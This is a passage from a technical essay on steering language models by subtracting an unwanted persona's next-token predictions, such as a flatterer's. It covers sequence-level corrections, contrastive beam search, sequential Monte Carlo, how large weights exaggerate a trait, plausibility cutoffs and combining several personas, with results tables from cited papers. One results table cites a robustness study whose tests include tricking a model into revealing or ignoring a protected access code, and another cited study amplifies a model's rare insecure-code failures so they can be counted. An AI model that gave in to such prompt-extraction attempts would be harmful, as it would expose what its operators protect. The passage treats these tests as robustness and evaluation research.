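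Sampling from the persona itself meets the condition. The factor is the persona ratio of the text, and for an unfinished text with ratio R, the average over continuations is

Σ p0(f) × R × p1(f) / p0(f) = R × Σ p1(f) = R

Conditioning on absence meets it too. Its factor is one minus the persona posterior, leaving out a constant. If the posterior is π after an unfinished text, a continuation f multiplies it by p1(f) / p0(f), so the average is

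Σ p0(f) × (1 − π × p1(f) / p0(f)) = 1 − π

The single-step absence rule therefore gives the right distribution over whole texts as long as the program updates the posterior correctly after each token. (Both proofs assume that the reference gives some probability to everything the persona might write.)

Subtraction fails because its factor is a power of the ratio, and the average of a power generally differs from the power of the average. Smaller powers fail too. If we weight the two prompts equally by multiplying the square roots of their probabilities, the correction is 0.89 for A and 1 for B, so the per-token rule gives A a slightly too high probability, 0.5 instead of 0.472.

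Takagi and Sugiyama's stricter form of absence also needs a correction. With their exponent λ set to 4, the whole-text version gives A a probability of 0.554, while choosing one token at a time gives 0.5.

The exact rule also gives wrong probabilities if the posterior is wrong. Suppose the writers who aren't flatterers say "great" with a probability of 0.225 at every position, as in the earlier example. After one "great", the posterior should rise from 0.2 to 0.4, and the reference probability of a second "great" is 0.375. A program that leaves the posterior at 0.2 computes (0.375 − 0.2 × 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.319 for the second "great" instead of the correct 0.225. Capping the posterior or scaling down the evidence, which the image methods need for stability, causes the same kind of error.

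### Contrastive beam search

Tan and colleagues respond to the missing correction by choosing between longer pieces of text. Their contrastive beam search keeps 16 partial answers. In each round, the ordinary prompt extends every answer by up to 32 tokens. The program then scores each answer by the average, over its tokens, of

log b + (1/α) × (log p₊ − log p₋)

where b is the ordinary prompt's probability for the token, p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities under the prompts for excellent and wrong reasoning, and 1/α is the weight. The four best answers survive, and the program copies each of them four times for the next round. At the end it returns the finished answer with the highest score.

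This method uses the contrast only to choose which pieces to keep and does not change the next-token probabilities. The search also looks for a high-scoring answer instead of sampling from the target. The target depends on the sum of the token scores, but the search averages them to avoid a bias towards answers of a certain length.

A theorem in the paper bounds the error from ignoring everything after the current piece. It assumes that no token's log-ratio exceeds r_max in size. With T tokens in the text, K tokens in a piece and t tokens already written, the total variation distance from the target at one step is at most

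tanh((T − t − K) × r_max / α)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The bound shrinks to zero near the end of the text, where little future remains to ignore. Over the whole text, the error is at most

(r_max / α) × T × (T − K) / (2K)

The corresponding bound for per-token reweighting is about K times larger, which is the theoretical argument for working in pieces.

At realistic lengths, neither bound guarantees anything. The experiments allow up to 3,072 tokens in pieces of 32, with weights of 0.25 and 0.7. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. At the smaller weight, the whole-text bound passes 1 once r_max is above about 0.00003. A tighter version applies if the log-ratio averages zero under the ordinary prompt at every step, but it passes 1 once r_max is above about 0.02. In the flatterer example, "great" alone has a log-ratio of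 0.69, well above both thresholds. The theorem also describes a sampler, whereas the program keeps the top four.

The experiments tested four models on competition mathematics (MATH500), Python programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The baselines included ordinary beam search, which uses the same procedure with a weight of zero, and power sampling, which favours complete answers to which the model already assigns high probability. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers for ordinary beam search, power sampling at the better of two temperatures, and contrastive beam search at weights of 0.25 and 0.7.

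| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 39.8 / 43.0 / 48.0 / 43.6 | 20.7 / 28.7 / 23.8 / 32.9 | 9.1 / 13.1 / 10.6 / 13.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 65.6 / 64.6 / 67.2 / 69.4 | 56.0 / 56.1 / 60.4 / 58.5 | 17.7 / 24.1 / 24.7 / 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 / 62.6 / 61.0 / 64.0 | 70.7 / 73.8 / 74.4 / 73.2 | 24.7 / 28.3 / 31.3 / 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 43.2 / 43.0 / 46.2 / 45.8 | 49.4 / 53.7 / 51.2 / 51.8 | 29.3 / 30.3 / 36.9 / 25.8 |

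Tan and colleagues count their method as best or tied for best in 11 of the 12 settings, using the better of the two weights in each. The exception is DeepSeek-Math on HumanEval, where power sampling does better, and the tie is Qwen3.5-0.8B on GPQA. With the weight fixed in advance, the method would have led in 8 settings with 0.25, or in 7 with 0.7, including the tie. On GPQA, DeepSeek-Math scored 36.9% at one weight and 25.8% at the other, so a bad choice of weight can lose more accuracy than the method gains.

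The contrast itself seems to matter. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 38.0% on MATH500 with a pair of prompts that only assigned answers to "control group one" and "control group two", 39.8% with no extra prompts, and 50.9% with the real pair. (The main results give 48.0% at best for the same model and benchmark.) Ordinary beam search with 24 answers instead of 16 still scored below contrastive beam search on MATH500 for all four models, if one again takes the better weight. Contrastive beam search took about one and a half times as long as ordinary beam search with 16 answers.

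None of the baselines is a per-token contrast, so the experiments don't measure what is lost by applying the same prompts and weight at every token. The results show that a contrast can help choose between pieces of an answer, but not whether the usual per-token method, which needs less compute, would have done as well.

The closest hint is an experiment that varied the length of the pieces. Accuracy peaked at 32 tokens and fell for shorter and longer pieces. The paper explains that 16 tokens give too little text to judge, while long pieces leave few chances to change course. But even with short pieces, the method generates text first and selects afterwards, so the experiment doesn't test per-token reweighting.

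### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo samples from a sequence-level target by growing many copies of a text at once. For persona subtraction, each step would work as follows:

1. Extend: every copy gains one token, drawn with the ordinary per-token subtraction rule.
2. Reweight: the program multiplies each copy's weight by N, the total that the rule divided by at that step.
3. Resample: the program draws a new set of copies in proportion to the weights and makes the weights equal again. A heavy copy may appear several times and a light one may vanish.

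The second step restores the totals that per-token reweighting removed, and it takes almost no extra computation because the rule has already computed N. In the two-token example, 1,000 copies would split into about 500 that start with A and 500 that start with B. At the second position, N is 2.78 after A and 1 after B. Resampling in proportion to these weights leaves about 735 copies that start with A, which matches the target.

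Programs usually resample only when the weights have become very unequal. They measure this by the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 819 out of 1,000, so most programs would carry the weights forward.

The correction comes only once the difference between A and B shows up. That happens one token after the choice here, but it might take a hundred tokens in a real reply, and by then resampling may have removed every copy that started with A. The method is exact only in the limit of infinitely many copies. Loula and colleagues point out that, without resampling, the number of copies needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the per-token distribution.

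They also note that the target exists only if Z is finite. An upper limit on the factor guarantees a finite Z, but the factor in subtraction has no upper limit, because a text can be arbitrarily unlikely under the persona prompt. The simplest remedy is to cap the length of the reply.

### Results with constraints

Most tests of this method impose constraints, such as valid grammar, instead of contrasting prompts. The usual per-token approach bars every token that would break the constraint and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which can lead to dead ends. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence in which no word may exceed five letters. A model may write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then it has no natural way to continue.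 Here N is the total probability of the permitted tokens, which is tiny at this point, so resampling removes the copy.

Their tests covered five tasks. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are accuracies, except for molecules, where they measure how drug-like the result is.

| Task | Per-token constraint, one text | Ten unconstrained texts, invalid ones discarded | Sequential Monte Carlo, five copies |
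|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.569 | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| JSON documents | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.903 |
| Stating a planning goal | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.528 |
| Molecules | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.568 |
| Text patterns | 0.993 | 0.781 | 0.990 |

The correction made a large difference for planning goals and none for molecules and text patterns. Lipkin and colleagues explain that the checks in the last two tasks are exact. They allow a partial text only if some valid text begins with it, so dead ends can't occur. The corrected method also used five copies, while the uncorrected one produced a single text. More attempts alone can't explain the gain for planning goals, where ten unconstrained texts reached only 0.205, but they might explain the gain for database queries. The corrected runs took 2.6 to 5 times as long as the uncorrected ones.

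Loula and colleagues separated the effects of the method's parts more carefully. Their system combined a grammar with slower checks, such as running a partial program to see whether it crashes. Most of the improvement came from the slow checks and the resampling. Reweighting by N often raised accuracy and never lowered it significantly, but the gains were modest, and with the slow checks in place it helped only with database queries. However, in the example they examined from each task, leaving out the reweighting made the approximation of the target significantly worse. So a distribution can be measurably wrong with little loss of accuracy in its answers. They add that per-token constraints may cause less bias in code-like tasks than in ordinary prose, where persona prompts are usually used.

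### Estimating the future by trial

A program can also estimate the future correction directly by writing several continuations and averaging their factors. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with two trial continuations at a time. The method writes 16 answers block by block and resamples them according to a reward. When resampling duplicates a poor answer, the program proposes a new final block for the duplicate and uses the estimated correction to decide whether to accept the new block.

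On HumanEval, this solved 87.8%, 85.4% and 78.1% of the problems with three 7-billion-parameter models. Sequential Monte Carlo with the same reward but no lookahead solved 78.7%, 75.0% and 62.8%. The paper credits the gain to the lookahead, but the full method also rewrites the last block of poor answers, and the comparison removes both features together. The reward came from unit tests and trained verifiers, which indicate correctness much more directly than a persona ratio indicates flattery.

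Trial continuations would give noisy estimates for persona subtraction. In the 20-word example, the true correction is about 10,000, but a typical continuation under the reference has a factor of only about 120. Most of the average comes from rare continuations full of "risky" and "flawed", and a sample of two would nearly always contain none of them.

The successes with constraints are also a poor guide to what the correction would do for a persona. With a constraint, N is at most 1 and is smallest near a dead end, so reweighting helps the text avoid failure. In subtraction, N is at least 1 and is largest where the flatterer and the reference disagree most, so reweighting multiplies the copies that have reached a verdict. Subtraction has no such dead ends even without the correction, because every token the reference allows keeps some probability.

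### A test where the correction changed little

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, compared corrected and uncorrected answers side by side. Their method has a model reason through a problem several times and then write one answer that fits all of the reasoning. It multiplies the next-token probabilities that follow from each line of reasoning and rescales at every token:

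q(x) ∝ p(x | reasoning 1) × p(x | reasoning 2) × … × p(x | reasoning K)

The intended target multiplies the probabilities of whole answers, so this rule also leaves out a future correction. To see how much that matters, Arzhantsev and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming-contest problems, with four lines of reasoning per answer. They used sequential Monte Carlo with eight copies of the answer, then with one, which is the same as making no correction.

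The eight copies diverged enough to trigger resampling 2.74 times per problem on average, but the two settings produced almost the same final programs. Of the 62 problems where both settings produced usable Python code, 41 had identical programs and 15 had programs differing only in variable names or imports. The researchers read the remaining 6 pairs and judged that they implemented the same logic. They kept the per-token version, which needs less compute, as their main method.

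This is good evidence that a real correction can leave the substance of a text unchanged. But the model had finished its reasoning before the comparison began, and that reasoning had probably settled which algorithm to write. All the factors in the product also favour the same answer. In a persona contrast, the predictions under the two prompts differ from the first word, when the reply could still become a verdict, a question or a list of suggestions. This case could be tested by generating replies by persona subtraction with one copy and with eight, then measuring how often each set opens with a verdict and how flattering the verdicts are.

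## What does a large weight do to the text?

At a weight of 1, subtracting the flatterer's predictions gives the two critical words a combined probability of 0.68, but writers who aren't flatterers use them with a probability of only 0.46. A user who still finds the replies too flattering will probably raise the weight.

| Weight | great | sound | risky | flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
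| 1 | 0.095 | 0.227 | 0.394 | 0.284 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.126 | 0.457 | 0.395 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.459 | 0.476 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.212 | 0.788 |

To see where this leads, divide the new probability of one token x by that of another token y:

q(x) / q(y) = [p0(x) / p0(y)] × (ratio of y / ratio of x)^w

As the weight rises, the square bracket stays fixed, but the other factor grows without limit if x has the smaller persona ratio. All the probability therefore moves to the token with the smallest ratio, however rare that token is under the reference. For "flawed" against "risky", the formula gives 0.6 × 1.2^w, which passes 1 at a weight of 2.8 and reaches 99 at a weight of 28.

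"Flawed" ranks first because it is the word the flatterer avoids most, whether or not the plan has a flaw. Someone who wanted less flattery gets text that condemns everything. This is exaggeration, in which the text stays fluent and every word is plausible, but the trait has gone too far in the opposite direction. In degeneration, the text repeats itself, loses coherence or fills up with tokens that don't belong. The two need separate treatment because a rule that prevents degeneration can leave exaggeration unchanged.

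### Extrapolation beyond both prompts

Under the flatterer prompt, the odds of "flawed" against "sound" are 1 to 5. Under the reference they are 1 to 2. Each unit of weight multiplies them by another 2.5, so at a weight of 3 they are 7.8 to 1. In logarithms, this is a straight line through two points, continued past the second. The model never gave such odds under either prompt, and the rule simply assumes that the trend from flatterer to reference goes on at the same rate. (For comparison, the posterior odds would justify a weight of 3 only where the persona posterior was 0.75, and then only as an approximation.)

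Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, prove that a related method extrapolates in exactly this sense. Contrastive decoding subtracts the logits of a small language model from those of a large one, to remove the kinds of mistake that small models make. The proof assumes that each token's logit is a straight-line function of the logarithm of the model's size s:

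z(x, s) = a(x) + b(x) × log s

Putting this into the subtraction rule, with the large model as the reference, gives

(1 + w) × z(x, large) − w × z(x, small) = a(x) + b(x) × [(1 + w) × log(large) − w × log(small)]

The right side is the logit of a hypothetical model whose size is large × (large / small)^w. (Their version omits the factor 1 + w, as Zhong and colleagues' does.) For one of their pairs, with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters, a weight of 1 imitates a model with about 680 billion parameters, and a weight of 3 imitates one with 6.6 quadrillion. Nobody has trained a model near the second size, so we can't check whether the line still holds there.

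The extrapolation can fail much sooner when the answer is obvious, a tendency Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to "Bees", and both models give that word a high probability. The small model gives "Invertebrates" a very low probability, perhaps because the word is rare, while the large model gives it a higher one because it is a possible answer. The extrapolation then ranks "Invertebrates" first, although many invertebrates can't fly.

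A persona contrast can fail in the same way when the user's plan is excellent. Suppose the reference gives "great" a probability of 0.90 and "flawed" 0.10, and the flatterer prompt gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Subtraction with a weight of 1 raises the probability of "flawed" to 0.55, and a weight of 3 raises it to 0.99.

Chang and colleagues address this by replacing the line with a curve that levels off, fitted to models of intermediate size. With this curve, a model of 6.9 billion parameters predicted the answers in two test sets about as well as, or better than, a model of 12 billion. The equivalent for personas might be a series of prompts asking for increasing amounts of flattery, though reaching anything less flattering than the reference would still require extrapolation.

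### Ratios of tiny probabilities

In a real vocabulary, the token with the smallest ratio is often not a sensible word. Suppose the running example also included a fragment of computer code, with a probability of one in ten million under the reference and one in a billion under the flatterer prompt, giving a ratio of 0.01. Its probability would be 0.0003 at a weight of 2, 0.012 at 3, 0.31 at 4 and 0.94 at 5.

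The fragment has nothing to do with flattery, and its true ratio may well be 1. An error of less than one ten-millionth in p1 is enough to produce the ratio of 0.01, and training does little to make such small probabilities accurate. A large vocabulary makes this worse, because a large weight favors the token with the most extreme ratio. If 50,000 irrelevant tokens have log-ratios with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1, the lowest will typically be more than 4 below its true value, which turns a ratio of 1 into one below 1/50.

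*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the contrast between a large and a small model, reports a case of scoring tokens by the log-ratio alone. The subtraction rule ranks tokens the same way once the weight is so large that the reference probability no longer matters. In a passage where "1961" was a correct continuation, "NetMessage" got the highest score. The large model gave it a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, a ratio of 37,500. Under the subtraction rule, a weight of 2 would already rank "NetMessage" above a token to which both models gave a probability of 1.

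The same scoring also undervalues tokens that are certainly right. After "unic", the next token is almost bound to be "orn", and both models gave it a probability of about 0.99. The log-ratio for "orn" is therefore close to zero, lower than that of some bad continuations.

### How one odd token leads to others

Both runs continue the same text, so a code fragment mid-sentence makes more code or nonsense likely under both prompts. Subtraction acts only on differences between the two sets of predictions, so it doesn't specifically steer the text back towards sense.

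Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, measured how much a few tokens affect whether a text becomes repetitive. They generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model and found the point where each repetitive text began to loop. They replaced two tokens there with alternatives from the model's top two candidates and regenerated the rest. The share of repetitive texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with random sampling, and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding. The two tokens must account for the drop under greedy decoding, because it has no randomness, whereas some of the sampled texts might have escaped the loop anyway when regenerated.

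Lee and colleagues distinguish the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it at each step. The second matters more for long repetitions because it compounds with every step. If the chance of staying is 0.90, a loop has a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 more steps. If it is 0.99, that chance is 61%. The text stays in the loop because too few plausible tokens would lead out of it.

They didn't test prompt contrasts, but a large weight could plausibly raise both chances. Rare tokens lead the model into unfamiliar contexts, and moving most of the probability onto one token leaves less for the alternatives. Once the text is looping, the model predicts the repeated words almost perfectly under both prompts, so their ratios are close to 1 and the contrast does little to discourage them.

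### Fluency at weights from 0 to 4

The usual automatic measure of fluency is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A second model measures fluency by scoring the text that the steered model generated. A perplexity of 50 means that the scoring model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Schick and colleagues measured perplexity on human writing.

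In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) did this at nine weights from 0 to 4, with GPT-2 as the scoring model. The generator was LLaDA-Instruct, a masked diffusion language model, which starts with every position blank and gradually fills them in. They amplified a prompt against no prompt, so a weight of 0 means ordinary prompting. Each text had 64 tokens and had to meet a constraint that a program could check. The cells in the table give results at weights 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.

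| Constraint | Perplexity | Texts meeting the constraint, % |
|---|---|---|
| Three keywords | 43 / 32 / 37 / 45 / 124 | 69 / 86 / 77 / 84 / 77 |
| Ten keywords | 40 / 32 / 37 / 51 / 128 | 38 / 64 / 69 / 73 / 63 |
| Length | 255 / 121 / 125 / 257 / 1,364 | 33 / 88 / 79 / 81 / 57 |
| Sentiment | 84 / 31 / 36 / 53 / 132 | 59 / 67 / 65 / 64 / 58 |
| Several at once | 75 / 35 / 40 / 55 / 130 | 60 / 80 / 84 / 87 / 79 |

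On all seven tasks scored for fluency, perplexity was lowest at a weight of 0.5 and 3.6 to 11.2 times as high at a weight of 4. Most of the gain in success came by a weight of 1, after which success levelled off or fell while perplexity kept rising. In Dong and colleagues' persona tests, IFEval accuracy similarly rose at a weight of 1 and mostly fell at 2. The averages also don't show that, over 13 tasks, about 9% of prompts lost more than 10 percentage points of success at a weight of 4 without a compensating gain at any lower weight.

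The best weight of 0.5 may not apply to personas or to models that generate text from left to right. Perplexity also fails to detect some degeneration, because text that repeats one sentence is easy to predict. The rise in perplexity at large weights is therefore more likely to come from odd tokens and incoherence than from repetition.

Success rates can also be misleading. In another experiment, the model filled in several positions at once, and success on some constraints, such as using no commas, rose while perplexity got worse. Zhou and colleagues explain that damaged text can satisfy such a constraint trivially. A test that counts only flattering replies would have the same weakness, because it would count gibberish as not flattering.

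They also looked for the earliest point at which guidance was no longer needed for each text. Switching to ordinary prompting at that point lowered the success rate by at most about 3 percentage points on any of the 13 tasks, by their statistical test. It also lowered perplexity on 11 of the 12 tasks where they could compare it. In the three groups of tasks they studied more closely, 55% to 78% of the positions were still blank at the typical switch.

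This suggests subtracting a persona's predictions only near the start of a reply. That might help less with flattery than with keywords, because a keyword stays in the text once the model has written it, while a reply that opens honestly can still end with a compliment.

### Divergence as a measure of strength

The weight is a poor measure of how far the text has moved, because the same weight has less effect when the prompts differ less. Suppose a milder flatterer prompt has log-ratios half as large as those in the running example, apart from a constant that normalisation removes. A weight of 6 with the milder prompt then gives the same distribution as a weight of 3 with the original prompt.

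The KL divergence from the reference, the average of log(q/p0) under q, measures the change in the distribution directly. It is 0 when subtraction changes nothing. In the running example it is 0.19 at a weight of 1, 0.49 at 2, 0.71 at 3 and 1.27 at 10. It rises toward 1.90 (−log 0.15) as the probability of "flawed" approaches 1. Both combinations of prompt and weight in the previous paragraph have a divergence of 0.71.

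Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, needed such a measure to estimate how often a model makes a mistake that training has made very rare. They apply the same rule to two versions of a model instead of two prompts, subtracting the fine-tuned model's predictions from those of the model it started from. This makes the mistake common enough to count. In their main task, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret codes without revealing anything through its running time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test.

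They compared six further-trained versions, three trained towards the secure code and three towards the failure, and reversed the sign of the contrast for the latter three. The failure rates followed different curves when plotted against the weight, and versions with more training needed smaller weights for the same effect. The six curves roughly coincided when plotted against the KL divergence of the whole completion, while the failure rate changed by a factor of about 10,000. A program can estimate this divergence by adding up the token-level values along generated texts, so nobody has to label failures.

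Matching the divergence instead of the weight could also make comparisons between prompts fairer, such as Dong and colleagues' comparison of default and explicit references. The evidence so far comes from one model on a short coding task, where all six versions started with the same failure rate. The divergence also doesn't capture direction, so a harsh reply and a garbled one can be equally far from the reference.

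Longer coding tasks gave some evidence that amplified behaviour can differ in kind from ordinary behaviour. Reichherzer and colleagues measured what share of a model's ordinary failures also appeared, as the same program, among the amplified failures. It was at least 90% in seven of the 12 cases but at most 12% in three others. Those three had only 5 to 21 ordinary failures each, so their percentages are rough. Still, a strong contrast can evidently make a failure frequent while producing few of the forms it normally takes.

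### The plausibility cutoff

Li and colleagues' remedy for "NetMessage" was to bar tokens that the large model finds implausible. For persona subtraction, the corresponding rule allows a token x only if

p0(x) ≥ c × max p0(y), with the maximum taken over every token y

They set c to 0.1. In the running example, the largest reference probability is 0.30, so the threshold is 0.03. The code fragment's probability is far below that, so it is excluded, while the four words stay. The threshold rises with the model's confidence. When "orn" has a probability of 0.99, no other token can reach the threshold, so the contrast has no effect and the model finishes the word correctly.

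With this cutoff, even ranking tokens by the log-ratio alone produced good text. Human raters preferred its coherence 2.6 times as often as that of text from nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens. So a cutoff can prevent much of the degeneration even in the limit of a large weight. However, Li and colleagues were moving away from a weaker model, where going too far may still improve the writing, whereas going too far from a flatterer makes the text harsh.

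*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined a cutoff of 0.1 with a prompt contrast that amplified the system prompt. The tests included requests that conflict with the system prompt, conversations full of unrelated tasks, and attempts to trick the model into revealing or ignoring an access code. The table gives the percentage of tests passed at amplifying weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, for a standard chat model and the same model after further training to follow system prompts.

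| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written requests | 51.9 / 54.4 / 55.6 | 66.5 / 66.1 / 66.1 |
| Unrelated tasks as distractions | 63.3 / 78.2 / 76.8 | 81.3 / 82.1 / 83.9 |
| Access codes | 55.4 / 59.8 / 61.0 | 77.8 / 78.8 / 79.2 |
| Checkable constraints in the system prompt | 66.6 / 75.5 / 75.1 | 84.0 / 85.1 / 83.4 |

The contrast clearly helped the standard model on two tests and made little difference to the further-trained one. All these runs used the cutoff, so they don't show how much it contributed. Mu and colleagues varied c separately and found that the cutoff gave "modest gains". But they did this on the further-trained model, which gained little from the contrast, and with weights no greater than 1. A cutoff should matter more when the weight is larger or the ratios are noisier. *PromptCD*, for example, lost more than half of its usable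 answers with Llama 2 when it ran without a cutoff.

The cutoff departs from the Bayesian reading because it ignores the persona ratio. By Bayes' rule, a rare word that a flatterer would never use is strong evidence against a flatterer, and conditioning on the flatterer's absence makes the word slightly more likely. The cutoff gives the word a probability of zero, so the resulting distribution is no longer that of "everyone except the flatterer". If each token from an ordinary writer has an independent 1% chance of being barred, the cutoff rules out about 87% of ordinary writers' 200-token texts. There is still a case for the rule, because a ratio of two badly estimated probabilities is poor evidence and ignoring it may be wiser than trusting it.

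The cutoff also can't fix exaggeration, because the exaggerated words are plausible. "Flawed" passes easily at c = 0.1, and at a large weight it still gets nearly all the probability. A c above 0.5 excludes it, but then "risky" becomes the most likely word. With c above 0.83, only "great" and "sound" remain, and "sound" is the more likely of the two. No value of c restores the mixture of verdicts that an honest adviser would give, and Chang and colleagues warn that a strict cutoff makes the text less varied. Reducing the exaggeration in this example requires a smaller weight.

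## Can several personas be subtracted at once?

A user who wants less flattery may want less alarm and less jargon too. The subtraction rule extends to a list of unwanted personas with one more factor for each. With p1, p2 and so on for the personas' next-token distributions and w1, w2 and so on for their weights, it becomes

q(x) ∝ p0(x) × (p1(x) / p0(x))^(−w1) × (p2(x) / p0(x))^(−w2) × …

In logarithms, the rule multiplies each persona's log-ratio by that persona's weight and subtracts the results. Each token requires one run of the model per persona and one for the reference. *PoEM* (2026) uses the same formula, but adds the log-ratios, to combine several existing models that share a reference. Like this rule, its token-by-token version leaves out the future correction.

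### A product of experts

Multiplying distributions and renormalising gives a product of experts. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) shows that a contrast of logits is such a product. With one persona and a weight of 1, the rule is p0 × p0 × 1/p1, so two of the three experts are the reference and the third is the inverse of the flatterer's distribution. When normalised, this inverted expert gives "great" 0.047, "sound" 0.112, "risky" 0.280 and "flawed" 0.561. Each further persona adds another copy of the reference and another inverted expert.

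Bayes' rule also leads to a product, but only under two conditions. The traits must be independent given the text, including the candidate token x:

P(neither trait | text, x) = P(not trait 1 | text, x) × P(not trait 2 | text, x)

The second condition is that each factor must equal the probability that its trait is absent, which is one minus the posterior after x. Subtraction instead uses the posterior raised to the power −w, so it violates this condition even when the first holds.

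The first condition can also fail when the traits are unrelated in the population. For example, a reply full of exclamation marks is evidence that the writer is a flatterer and that the writer is excitable. Learning that the writer is excitable then makes a flatterer less likely, because excitability already explains the exclamation marks. The traits are therefore dependent given the text. Correlations in the training data add to the problem. *CoInD* (2025), a study of image models, shows that a model trained on correlated attributes learns each attribute as it appears in that data, and traces failures of conditional independence to this. If most flattery in the training data is also excitable, a flatterer prompt will bring in exclamation marks too.

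### The flatterer and the alarmist

Personas can also exclude each other. Suppose the pool of writers contains alarmists as well as flatterers, nobody is both, and each persona has a posterior of 0.2. Conditioning on the absence of both removes each persona's share of the probability:

r(x) = (p0(x) − π1 × p1(x) − π2 × p2(x)) / (1 − π1 − π2)

This rule adds one term to the rule for a single persona. The table compares it with subtracting each persona at a weight of 1. In the last column, we average the two personas' probabilities and subtract the average with a weight of 1.

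| Next token | Reference | Flatterer | Alarmist | Both absent, exact rule | Both subtracted | Average subtracted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.283 | 0.417 | 0.260 |
| sound | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.423 |
| risky | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.217 | 0.145 | 0.196 |
| flawed | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.121 |

Subtracting both personas to reduce flattery and alarm can increase flattery, as it does here by making "great" more likely than it was under the reference. The flatterer's ratio of 2 halves the word's score, but the alarmist uses "great" only a sixth as often as the reference does, and dividing by that ratio multiplies the score by 6. The exact rule can't make "great" more likely in this way, because the alarmist's avoidance of the word barely raises its score. Averaging first also avoids the problem, since it treats "a flatterer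 or an alarmist" as one persona. The exact rule for exclusive personas does the same, using an average weighted by the posteriors.

If we wrongly treat the two traits as independent but keep the correct factors, the results are 0.280, 0.362, 0.222 and 0.135, all within 0.006 of the exact values. In this example, the form of the factors affects the results far more than the relation between the personas does. The relation matters more when the posteriors are large. For small log-ratios, the correct weight on the flatterer is π1 / (1 − π1 − π2) if the personas exclude each other and π1 / (1 − π1) if they are independent. These weights are 0.33 and 0.25 when both posteriors are 0.2, but 4.5 and 0.82 when both are 0.45.

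*Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues, 2026) derives such rules for image models. It proves that guidance for a request built from AND, OR and NOT is exact if every AND joins independent parts and every OR joins parts that are independent or mutually exclusive. The weights in these rules depend on the posteriors, which the program has to estimate. The paper compares these weights with constant ones on coloured handwritten digits and pictures of simple 3D shapes. The table gives the percentage of images that satisfied the request, first with constant weights and then with posterior-dependent ones.

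| Request | Coloured digits | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 80.4 / 80.4 | 82.4 / 82.4 |
| NOT | 99.5 / 96.5 | 98.7 / 96.4 |
| OR, mutually exclusive | 77.0 / 98.0 | 63.3 / 94.3 |
| OR, independent | 76.7 / 97.2 | 74.4 / 96.0 |
| Random formulas with five operators | 75.2 / 94.4 | 57.9 / 87.6 |

The two methods tie on AND and differ most on OR. With constant weights, a request for one attribute or another tends to produce images that mix the two or have both. Constant weights did slightly better on NOT, but unsteered images already satisfied 90.0% and 87.5% of those requests, and the score doesn't penalise distortion of the permitted images. Avoiding two personas means NOT (flatterer OR alarmist), which needs both operations where the methods differ, but the published scores don't report that combination separately.

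### Naming the same persona twice

Suppose a user lists "flatterer" and "sycophant", and the model makes identical predictions under the two prompts. Subtracting each with a weight of 1 divides by the same ratio twice, which is the same as subtracting the flatterer with a weight of 2. But conditioning on the absence of both should give the same result as conditioning on the absence of one, because ruling out the same persona again adds no information.

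| Rule | great | sound | risky | flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, persona named once | 0.095 | 0.227 | 0.394 | 0.284 |
| Subtraction, persona named twice | 0.022 | 0.126 | 0.457 | 0.395 |
| Exact absence, named once or twice | 0.225 | 0.3125 | 0.2875 | 0.175 |
| Absence rule that wrongly assumes independence, named twice | 0.164 | 0.316 | 0.321 | 0.198 |
| Absence rule that wrongly assumes exclusion, named twice | 0.100 | 0.333 | 0.350 | 0.217 |

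The last two rows show that the absence rules double count as well if they start from the wrong relation. All the correct versions come from one identity:

P(neither) = 1 − P(first) − P(second) + P(both)

P(both) is zero if the personas exclude each other, and it is the product of the two posteriors if they are independent. If the two names refer to the same persona, P(both) equals P(first), which cancels the second persona's term and leaves the rule for a single persona.

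Real personas mostly fall between these cases, so P(both) needs its own estimate, perhaps from a third prompt that describes a writer with both traits. This soon becomes impractical, because ten overlapping personas have 1,023 possible combinations. Lists of unwanted traits also usually include many near-synonyms, and subtracting five of them at a weight of only 0.4 each can act like subtracting one persona at a weight of 2.

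### The problem that a weighted sum solves

The combined rule doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule. In their language model arithmetic, Dekoninck and colleagues derive it from an optimisation problem. Given distributions Q1 to Qn, they look for the distribution P that minimises

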